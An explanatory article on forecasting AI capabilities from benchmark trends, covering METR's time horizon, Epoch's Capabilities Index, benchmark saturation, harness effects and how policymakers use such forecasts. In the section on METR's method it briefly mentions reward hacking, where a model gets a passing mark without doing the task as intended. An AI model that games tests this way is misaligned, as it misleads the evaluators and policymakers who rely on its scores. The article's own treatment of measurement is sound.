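# Forecasting AI capabilities from benchmark trends: policy uses and limits

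## What a benchmark forecast is and why policymakers want one

A benchmark forecast uses the test results of earlier artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make a prediction about future ones. Researchers give successive AI systems a set of tasks, plot the results against the systems' release dates, fit a line to the points and extend it into the future. Governments, AI companies and campaigners cite these forecasts when they argue about what AI will be able to do, how soon, and what to do before then.

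A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right. GPQA, for example, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the subject, or working towards one, scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with free use of the web (Karnofsky, 2025, *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*). An AI system reached 59.5% within four months of GPQA's publication, and OpenAI's o1 model later scored higher than the experts.

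Forecasters mostly care about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. This group changes fast. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the lead changed hands "again" in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a scorecard that both companies cite.

The line through the plotted results is a trend line, and extending it beyond the last data point is extrapolation. When a quantity grows exponentially, forecasters describe how fast it grows by its doubling time, the time it takes to double. Suppose that the best models today can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. It would reach two hours after four months and eight hours after a year. The length after time t is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the length today and d is the doubling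 time. After two years, it would be 64 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work. With a doubling time of seven months, it would be about 11 hours, so a three-month difference in the estimated doubling time changes the two-year forecast nearly sixfold.

On an ordinary graph, the four-month curve stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. Researchers therefore often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, which makes a change of pace easy to spot, though readers who miss the axis labels may think very fast growth is gradual.

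### The two measures behind most of the argument

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend line. Models soon saturate it, meaning that the best ones score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to tell them apart. Researchers then write a harder test, but nobody can compare its scores with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody can forecast the scores of much later models on today's tests, because tests hard enough to challenge those models do not exist yet.

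Two measures avoid this problem, and they dominate the debate. The nonprofit METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so the horizon indicates how difficult a task the model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model works alone for two hours, and that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The research organisation Epoch AI produces the other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model.

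The doubling times of four and seven months in the example above are close to measured values for the time horizon. METR (2026) found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, over a series that starts with GPT-2 (2019). By April 2026 it was doubling every three to four months, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express. The same article describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart closely for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

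### From the test to the decision

Between a test and a decision lie eight steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

1. Researchers choose the tasks. They favour tasks that a computer can mark, and models may be better at those than at other work. When METR added tasks that call for judgment in November 2026, models proved weaker at them than at coding, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relates.
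2. They run the models and score them. A developer can tune a model to do well on a known benchmark, which inflates the score, while testers who give a model poor tools or too little computing time will deflate it.
3. They put the scores on a common scale. Any such scale simplifies: *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, assumes that one number can capture a model's capabilities and concedes in the same sentence that this is false.
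4. They fit a curve to the points. The points can be very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a confidence interval (a range that expresses sampling error, provided the statistical model is right) of 5 to 66 hours.
5. They extend the curve. This takes for granted that whatever drove past progress will go on driving it at the same pace, and the pace may drop or pick up.
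6. Someone translates the result into real work or real danger. Here a finding about test tasks can turn into a claim about a profession, or a weapon, that nobody tested.
7. Someone draws the chart. A clean line without its error bars looks like a law of nature, and readers see more in it than its makers put there. Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, has complained of people "reading too much into the graph", in a remark that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes.
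8. Someone acts on it. A government may wait for certainty and move too late, or it may spend money and goodwill on a danger that does not arrive on schedule.

Mistakes made early in this sequence are hard to see at the end. A minister can't tell from a chart whether the tasks were unusually easy to mark, which would make the models look too capable for the work the minister has in mind, or whether the testers gave the models too little computing time, which would make them look too weak. Because these errors have opposite effects, it isn't safe to assume that all errors lean one way.

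### Why policymakers look ahead

Laws and institutions take years to build. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT was released while the Act was still being negotiated, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how US requirements for independent audits of AI companies were still slowly taking shape in late 2026 through state laws, agreements with the White House and bargaining in Congress. Meanwhile, outside evaluators had access only where company policy allowed it.

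Models change within months. In the METR estimates that Lee lists, GPT-4 (March 2023) managed tasks of about 4 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, which was two months older. A law may have a lead time of two years between the decision to act and the date it takes effect. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the models on the market at that date will have a horizon 64 times as long as those available to the law's drafters. If it doubles every seven months, the horizon will be about 11 times as long. In either case, a legislature that regulates only what it can currently observe is writing rules for products that will be long out of date when the law takes effect.

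Karnofsky warns that risks such as automated cyberattacks, or the spread of expertise in chemical and biological weapons, may be impossible to observe at a given moment and important soon after. He grants that regulating a technology that does not exist yet is inherently hard, but he worries that waiting until the risks are well understood could mean waiting until they are already too high. One response he points to is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution if models turn out to have a stated capability. Such a promise needs no date, but the people who must have the precaution ready still need a forecast to give them some idea of how long they have.

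A forecast can be useful to policymakers without being precise. A government deciding whether to start training inspectors now mostly wants to know whether a capability is more likely two years away or fifteen. Whether benchmark trends can answer even that question depends on the specific claim someone bases on them.

### Three claims that people run together

People discussing AI trends often conflate three claims: that newer models score higher on tests, that they can do more useful or dangerous work, and that society will change in a specific way by a specific date.

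All three claims were circulating in November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The claim about scores was fairly precise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The claim about work had weaker evidence, since it relied on informal polls and interviews in which staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In the same weeks, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway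 process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Mother Jones, which quotes him, adds that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. A reader could accept the 1.9 figure but doubt the 12, because people don't judge their own productivity reliably, and could accept both figures but still doubt the 2027 claim.

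Claims that AI can do useful work need evidence from real work, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some from the company's own research projects. In October 2026, its agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor) completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, a model released eight months earlier had a 50% success rate at tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. The comparison is rough, because the tasks, the models and the ways of judging success all differ, but it suggests that time horizons measured on tidy test tasks overstate what similar systems do in messy real projects. OpenAI's figures were also rising fast, from 23% and 13% in March, so people can accurately cite the report as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate or that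 AI is advancing quickly.

Claims about society need further evidence, because a benchmark does not measure how soon firms will adopt a tool, what it costs, who is liable when it fails or how voters will react. People routinely draw such conclusions from benchmarks anyway. Second Thoughts complains that readers widely took METR's original 2025 study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years, although the study did not address that question. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who goes in two sentences from exponential growth in METR's measure and the ECI to "very short timelines", meaning that transformative AI will arrive soon.

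Sceptics make a similar jump in the other direction. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which software developers who used AI tools took 19% longer to do their work, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. According to the New York Times article, sceptics seized on the result as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated a speedup of about 20%. The first trial was real evidence of how AI tools affected some developers' work at the time, but it could not show that test scores had stopped rising or that the next year's tools would be no better.

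### Extrapolations, surveys and scenarios

Only some predictions that give dates for AI developments come from trend lines, and it helps to know which ones. An extrapolation starts from measurements and a rule for extending them, so anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation, try a different curve and see how much the answer changes.

An expert survey collects judgments from people who can consider factors that benchmarks don't measure, such as a looming chip shortage. But the results depend on who is asked and how the question defines the event. Even people who work together on the same data can disagree widely. When a New York Times reporter asked METR's researchers how likely an intelligence explosion was to begin in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%.

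A scenario is a story about how one development might lead to another, usually told as a series of dated events. The best-known in this field is *AI 2027*, from Kokotajlo's group. Scenarios are good for showing consequences that are hard to see from a number alone, but they are fragile as predictions because every added event is another chance to be wrong. If five steps each have an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is only 33%.

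In practice, forecasters combine these kinds of forecast. A scenario can include a trend line, for instance. Witkin reports with some dismay in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project has described METR's benchmark as the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson combined a survey with an extrapolation. He asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, then extended their answers to estimate a wait of a century or more.

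Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses Hanson's estimate to argue against relying on extrapolation alone. He accepts that extrapolation often works for the rate of progress on tasks that models can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that they cannot do at all, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to assume that future AI will be a more polished version of present AI. His example is a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation. Erdil would instead reason from a task's intrinsic difficulty, using as a guide the computing power and learning data that a human brain needs for it. He admits that this approach also has large uncertainties, but it can offer some guidance on abilities that no model has yet shown, including some of those that worry policymakers most.

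## Scores with a ceiling and indices that combine them

No model can score above the ceiling of 100%, so scores on one benchmark tend to follow an S-curve over a long period, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. This happens even if the models' ability grows at a constant pace, so readers who mistake the score for the ability will see speed-ups and slowdowns that never happened.

### How steady progress comes to look uneven

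The questions in a benchmark vary in difficulty. A weak model fails nearly all of them, and a small improvement lets it answer only a few more. Once its ability is close to the difficulty of a typical question, the same small improvement lets it answer many more. When only the hardest questions remain, even a large improvement adds little to the score.

Researchers usually describe this pattern with the logistic function:

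score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's steepness, which determines how fast the score climbs as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds of the score, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, equal a(C − D), so they rise in a straight line with ability and have no ceiling.

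Suppose that the best score on a benchmark starts at 5%, and that steady progress adds 2 to the log-odds every year.

| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9 | 5.0% | |
| 1 | −0.9 | 28.0% | 23.0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 | 74.2% | 46.2 points |
| 3 | 3.1 | 95.5% | 21.3 points |
| 4 | 5.1 | 99.4% | 3.9 points |

The ratio of right answers to wrong ones grows by the same factor each year, about 7.4. But the yearly gain in the score doubles in the second year and falls below 4 points in the fourth. Someone who follows only the scores might conclude that AI progress had accelerated sharply and then stalled.

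Near the top of the curve, counting failures instead of successes makes continued progress easier to see. In the example, the failure rate drops from 25.8% to 4.5% and then to 0.6%. Scores near the bottom can also mislead. At the same steady pace, a score that starts at 0.1% would reach 0.7% after a year, 5% after two and 29% after three. The test would seem far beyond the models for two years, before the score rose sharply in the third.

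Both mistakes appear in an exchange from March 2026. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, had published charts with exponential curves drawn through the scores on four benchmarks. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply on Substack, points out that such curves must exceed the ceiling. One of the four benchmarks, GDPval, measures how often a model's work matches or beats a human expert's. Mollick's curve for it stood at 87% in early March and doubled every 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April.

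That objection is sound. But the reply also treats the flattening near the top as evidence that AI's improvement is slowing, which doesn't follow. It notes that GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 on GDPval by only 12 points, less than any earlier gain between successive models on the chart. That step, from 71% to 83%, adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, and the same increase in log-odds starting from 50% would have added 17 points. The GDPval scores are compatible with both a slowdown and steady progress, and five data points are too few to tell which occurred.

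Scores that level off near a benchmark's maximum are weak evidence of whether ability is still improving or has stalled. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so anyone who follows a single test for longer than that will mostly see scores near the maximum.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025 and 48% by May 2026. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026.

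By May, the score had risen by 43 points in ten months. A forecaster who extended a straight line for four more months would have predicted about 65% for September. In log-odds, the score had risen from −2.94 to −0.08, and extending that line gives 1.07, or about 74%. An exponential curve through the same two points gives 119%, which is impossible.

The actual result was far above both possible forecasts. Both lines reached 95% in the spring of 2027, about half a year too late. In log-odds, the score rose more in the four months after May (3.8) than in the ten months before (2.9), so the pace seems to have more than tripled.

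Some of that is probably an artefact. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A problem with a wrong answer in the key lowers the ceiling, because a model that solves it gets no credit. If, for illustration, a fifth of the original problems had this fault, solving 48% of all the problems would mean solving 60% of the sound ones, and the log-odds forecast for September would rise from 74% to 84%.

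Each score also comes from whichever model led at the time, so differences between scores reflect changes in how people ran the models as well as improvements in the models themselves. The log-odds scale removes the distortion near the ceiling but magnifies the effect of luck there. With 43 problems, a score of 97.6% means that about one remained unsolved. If the model had missed two, its log-odds would have been 3.0 instead of 3.7, a difference equal to two and a half months of progress at the earlier pace, and if it had missed none, they would have been infinite.

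Even allowing generously for all this, the May forecasts were too cautious. Someone who had concluded from a 5% score in July 2025 that the tier was safely out of reach would have made a much bigger mistake. GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

### What else moves a score

Faulty questions are common enough to matter on other benchmarks too. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every bug properly could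 lose up to 16 points, so scores might stall in the eighties because of faulty tests.

The same audit found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model can reproduce a memorized answer even if it can't solve a similar new problem, which raises its score. The two flaws therefore bias the score in opposite directions. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

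Testers can correct for some distortions if they know their size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) adjusts scores on one benchmark by subtracting the guessing rate from the raw score and dividing the result by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. If blind guessing earns 25%, as on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions cap the score at 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%. Finding the cap is the hard part because it requires an audit.

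Benchmark designers look for questions that current models fail, because a test those models already pass is useless for tracking progress. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of the benchmark's game-like environments, while the best frontier model scored 0.5%. A new benchmark like this starts at the bottom of its S-curve almost by design, and the steep part is still to come.

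Choosing questions this way can also make scores rise when models have not improved. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 1,000 questions, and the designers run it once and keep the 500 or so it fails. Its official score on the new benchmark is 0%, but it would get about half of those questions right if run again. Using several models and repeated attempts reduces this effect, though some of the first jump in scores on a new test may still be due to chance.

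Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model that gives it the task, stores what it has done and passes on its actions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The gap is 6.4 in log-odds, equivalent to more than three years of progress at the pace in the table above.

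Which score a forecaster should use depends on the question. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing models because every model is tested with the same harness. A government that wants to know the most a system could do for a determined user has reason to look at the 99.9%. A trend line should use the same kind of harness throughout.

Spending similarly affects scores, because a model allowed more computing time on a question often does better. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles, the reply to Mollick found that the top-scoring entry, a version of GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt. A Gemini 3 Pro entry scored lower and cost $1.27, and a GPT-5.1 entry scored lower than both and cost $0.28. Some of the apparent improvement in models on such a chart therefore comes from higher spending.

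### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A benchmark is most informative in the steep middle of its curve, so the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on benchmarks of different difficulty. It combines them using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same logistic formula as above. Every model has an ability C, which is its index score, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. Epoch estimates all of these values together, choosing those that best reproduce the whole collection of scores.

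This works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. Take three imaginary models, X, Y and Z, and two benchmarks that both have a steepness of 1. On the first benchmark X scores 27% and Y scores 73%, which puts Y two units above X. On the second, harder benchmark Y scores 12% and Z scores 50%, which puts Z two units above Y. Z is therefore four units above X, although the two have no benchmark in common. The second benchmark is also three units harder than the first. With more models on each benchmark, Epoch can also estimate the steepness from how quickly scores climb between models whose distance apart it can judge from other tests.

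The benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all the distances while halving every steepness. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no true zero, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than one at 150.

In autumn 2026 Epoch moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the change shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. The new version also estimates how likely one model is to be more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

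The method also shows what saturation costs in precision. If μ is the expected score and σ is the noise of the benchmark at a score of 50%, Epoch assumes that the noise at other scores is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), so scores near the ceiling vary less. But the curve is also flatter there, with a slope of aμ(1 − μ). Dividing the noise by the slope gives the resulting error in the ability estimate:

error in C ≈ 2σ / (a√(μ(1 − μ)))

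A benchmark's estimate of a model's ability is about 2.3 times as uncertain when the model scores 95% as when it scores 50%, and five times as uncertain when it scores 99%. This is a good reason for Epoch's rule that a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

Combining benchmarks does not remove their faults. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that developers can tune models for well-known tests and may publish only their best results, which is why Epoch also runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) tune more aggressively. If so, the index would make these models look closer to the frontier than they are. A highly specialised model can also get a low score even if it is excellent in its own field. This last limitation may be the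 most serious for a policymaker worried about one particular danger. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber capabilities.

### What a point means, and how fast points accumulate

Readers can interpret an index score once they translate it back into benchmark results. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, an equally difficult set of visual puzzles and a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. In the last row of the table, the index is assumed to rise by 14 points a year.

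| | WeirdML (steepness 0.08) | ARC-AGI (steepness 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time needed at 14 points a year | about 2.5 years | just under a year |

The same 10 points of progress add 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so an observer who saw only ARC-AGI would think AI was improving much faster than one who saw only WeirdML would. Benchmark designers can't easily avoid this. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive only within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy.

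Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the recent pace at 15.5 points a year, using data up to December 2025. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data accessed on 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The recent pace is therefore roughly 14 to 16 points a year, which is about the gain needed to raise an ARC-AGI score from 20% to a little over 80%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, fitted before either model came out, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 at the top of the range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point, but according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the score within days. The frontier gained 24 points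 in the 15 months from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, or 19 a year, but a rate calculated up to a new record will nearly always overstate the trend.

The index also shows a speed-up in 2024. In the analysis with data up to December 2025, the best fit was two straight lines that meet on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The exact date deserves little weight, because Epoch's 90% interval for it runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, had already warned that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break.

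Epoch later linked the change to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. In its April 2026 report, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve and checked how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. Using separate lines for reasoning models and all other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The same pattern appeared in METR's time horizon and in an index of mathematics benchmarks, but a fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

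### Whether the scale has a real unit

Claims about pace rely on the assumption that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The researcher Gregory Lewis objects that the data cannot establish this, because general capability has no natural unit.

Lewis compares capability with temperature. One more degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat whether the day is cold or warm, and physicists have a theory that explains why. Nobody has such a theory for capability. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but measuring how much better requires deciding what counts as an equal step. In the ECI, the logistic formula determines this, so a rise from 27% to 50% counts as the same improvement as a rise from 88% to 95%. Another S-shaped formula could fit the scores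 about as well and space the models differently, though he grants that this would mostly change details rather than the broad picture.

He thinks it matters more that the formula assigns every benchmark a curve of the same basic shape, whether the benchmark tests chess puzzles, science questions or coding. The formula can only shift and stretch that curve. Epoch relies on this assumption to separate changes in the models from changes in the tests. If small differences in ability affect scores more on new benchmarks than on old ones, scores will climb faster even if models improve at the same rate. Epoch can correct for this only to the extent that the shared shape is right.

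Something like this may have happened in 2024. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where those models excel. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He suspects that the index tilted towards the new models' strengths and that this explains some of the acceleration. METR's time horizon might have a similar flaw, in which case its agreement with the index would be weaker confirmation than it seems.

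Both sides can use the WeirdML results. WeirdML is a single test whose makeup did not change when reasoning models arrived, and it shows no acceleration, as Lewis would expect. Epoch has other explanations. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions for which developers have not been training their models, and there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with much confidence. Epoch also acknowledges that its evidence for a speed-up comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. Acceleration in those fields seems well supported, but it is much less clear whether it extends to AI capability in general.

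Comparing models that reached the same index level at different times could help resolve the dispute. If the bend comes from the measuring scale, it should occur at a particular level of the index, and models that reach that level a year late should also appear to speed up as they pass it. A real change in how companies build models should instead produce a bend at a particular date, or when each company adopted the new methods.

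Lewis's objection rules out some popular claims based on the index, such as that AI became twice as capable in a year, or that the latest model was a bigger advance than all the earlier ones together. It is less of a problem for estimating when models will pass some level, which is the use that matters most to policymakers. Relabelling the scale changes neither the order of the models nor the date on which a given curve crosses a given level. If the index rises from 150 by 14 points a year, it reaches 178 in two years. On a scale that doubles with every 5 index points, the same progress appears as an exponential curve, but it crosses the matching level on the same day. Epoch also gave its statistical model no release dates, so the fairly straight line it produced is a finding about the scores, even if the choice of tests contributed to it.

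The scale affects the forecast when the forecaster chooses which curve to extend, because most people choose a straight line, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The same two FrontierMath scores gave a forecast of 65% on one scale and 74% on the other. To decide which forecast to believe, a forecaster can check which kind of line better predicted later scores on earlier benchmarks. Arguing about which scale is the true one would not have settled the question.

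## Measuring AI by how long its tasks take people

A point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon comes from a similar logistic formula but uses a familiar unit, the time a person needs to do a task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. The familiar unit makes the results easy to discuss, but it also causes many misunderstandings. A time horizon of twelve hours, for example, is a point on a curve that METR fits to a model's passes and failures on one particular collection of tasks, though it sounds like a directly measured time.

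### From timed tasks to a success curve

The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Every task is self-contained, and a program marks each result as a success or failure.

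To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt it as quickly as they can with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR leaves out the failed ones and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

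METR has no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. Timings are missing more often for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring frontier models. METR has usable timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so 84% lack them, compared with about a fifth of the shorter tasks.

Next, METR uses a small practice set of tasks to pick a suitable harness for each model, then runs the model six times on every task in the main set. METR says reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing mark without doing the task as intended. They also check that the model had enough computing budget to finish. This process takes at least a week or two per model, which is one reason METR doesn't publish a horizon for every new release.

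The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

Here α reflects how strong the model is overall, and β is how much its log-odds drop each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the α and β that best match the model's record of passes and failures. Because a model tends to pass or fail closely related tasks together, METR gives each of them less weight, so that a family of nine related tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

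The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero, which is 2 to the power of α/β. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39, because a model with an 80% success rate has four successes for every failure. The suite does not need to contain a task of exactly either length.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

Using its original suite of 170 tasks, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes and the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve of success rate against task length.

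Task length halves 3.42 times between 289 and 27 minutes, since log₂(289/27) = 3.42. The log-odds of success rise from 0 to 1.39 over those halvings, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. Then α is 0.41 × log₂(289), or about 3.3. With this β, each doubling of task length cuts the ratio of successes to failures by a third.

| Task length for a person | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 92% |
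| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 30 hours | 26% |

The model's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, so the horizon doesn't separate the tasks it can do from those it can't. The model fails more than a quarter of the one-hour tasks and succeeds at a quarter of the 30-hour ones.

Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in how hard they are for a model, so a 50% success rate at a given length doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had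 the same outcome, whereas METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore adds little information, and METR needs more tasks to make its estimate more precise.

A curve this flat makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If Opus 4.5 had solved 60% of tasks at the 289-minute mark instead of 50%, its log-odds there would be 0.41 instead of zero. Doubling the task length lowers the log-odds by about that amount, so the horizon would double to over nine and a half hours. A better harness or a slightly different choice of tasks could easily change the success rate by ten percentage points.

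The same arithmetic shows why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. At 99% the log-odds are 4.6, so the task length has to halve 11.3 times, from 289 minutes to about 7 seconds. The formula's shape near 99% is mostly an assumption, because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, and successes and failures on tasks lasting hours largely determine them. The 7-second result therefore doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 starts making mistakes on any task longer than that.

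In a January 2026 note for METR on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the 2025 paper, wrote that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the entire suite has. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. METR still expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

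The 80% horizon is better supported, but it isn't an independent measurement either. Kwa points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, even if it does just as well on shorter ones as before. The extra successes flatten the fitted curve, which can move the point where it crosses 80% towards shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also confirmed an earlier METR finding that giving all models the same β usually improves predictions of results left out of the fit. With a common β, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information.

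### What the time horizon does not measure

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish sooner than people, partly because they can write in one attempt code that a programmer would write, test and rewrite. Doing many small jobs doesn't lengthen a model's horizon. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

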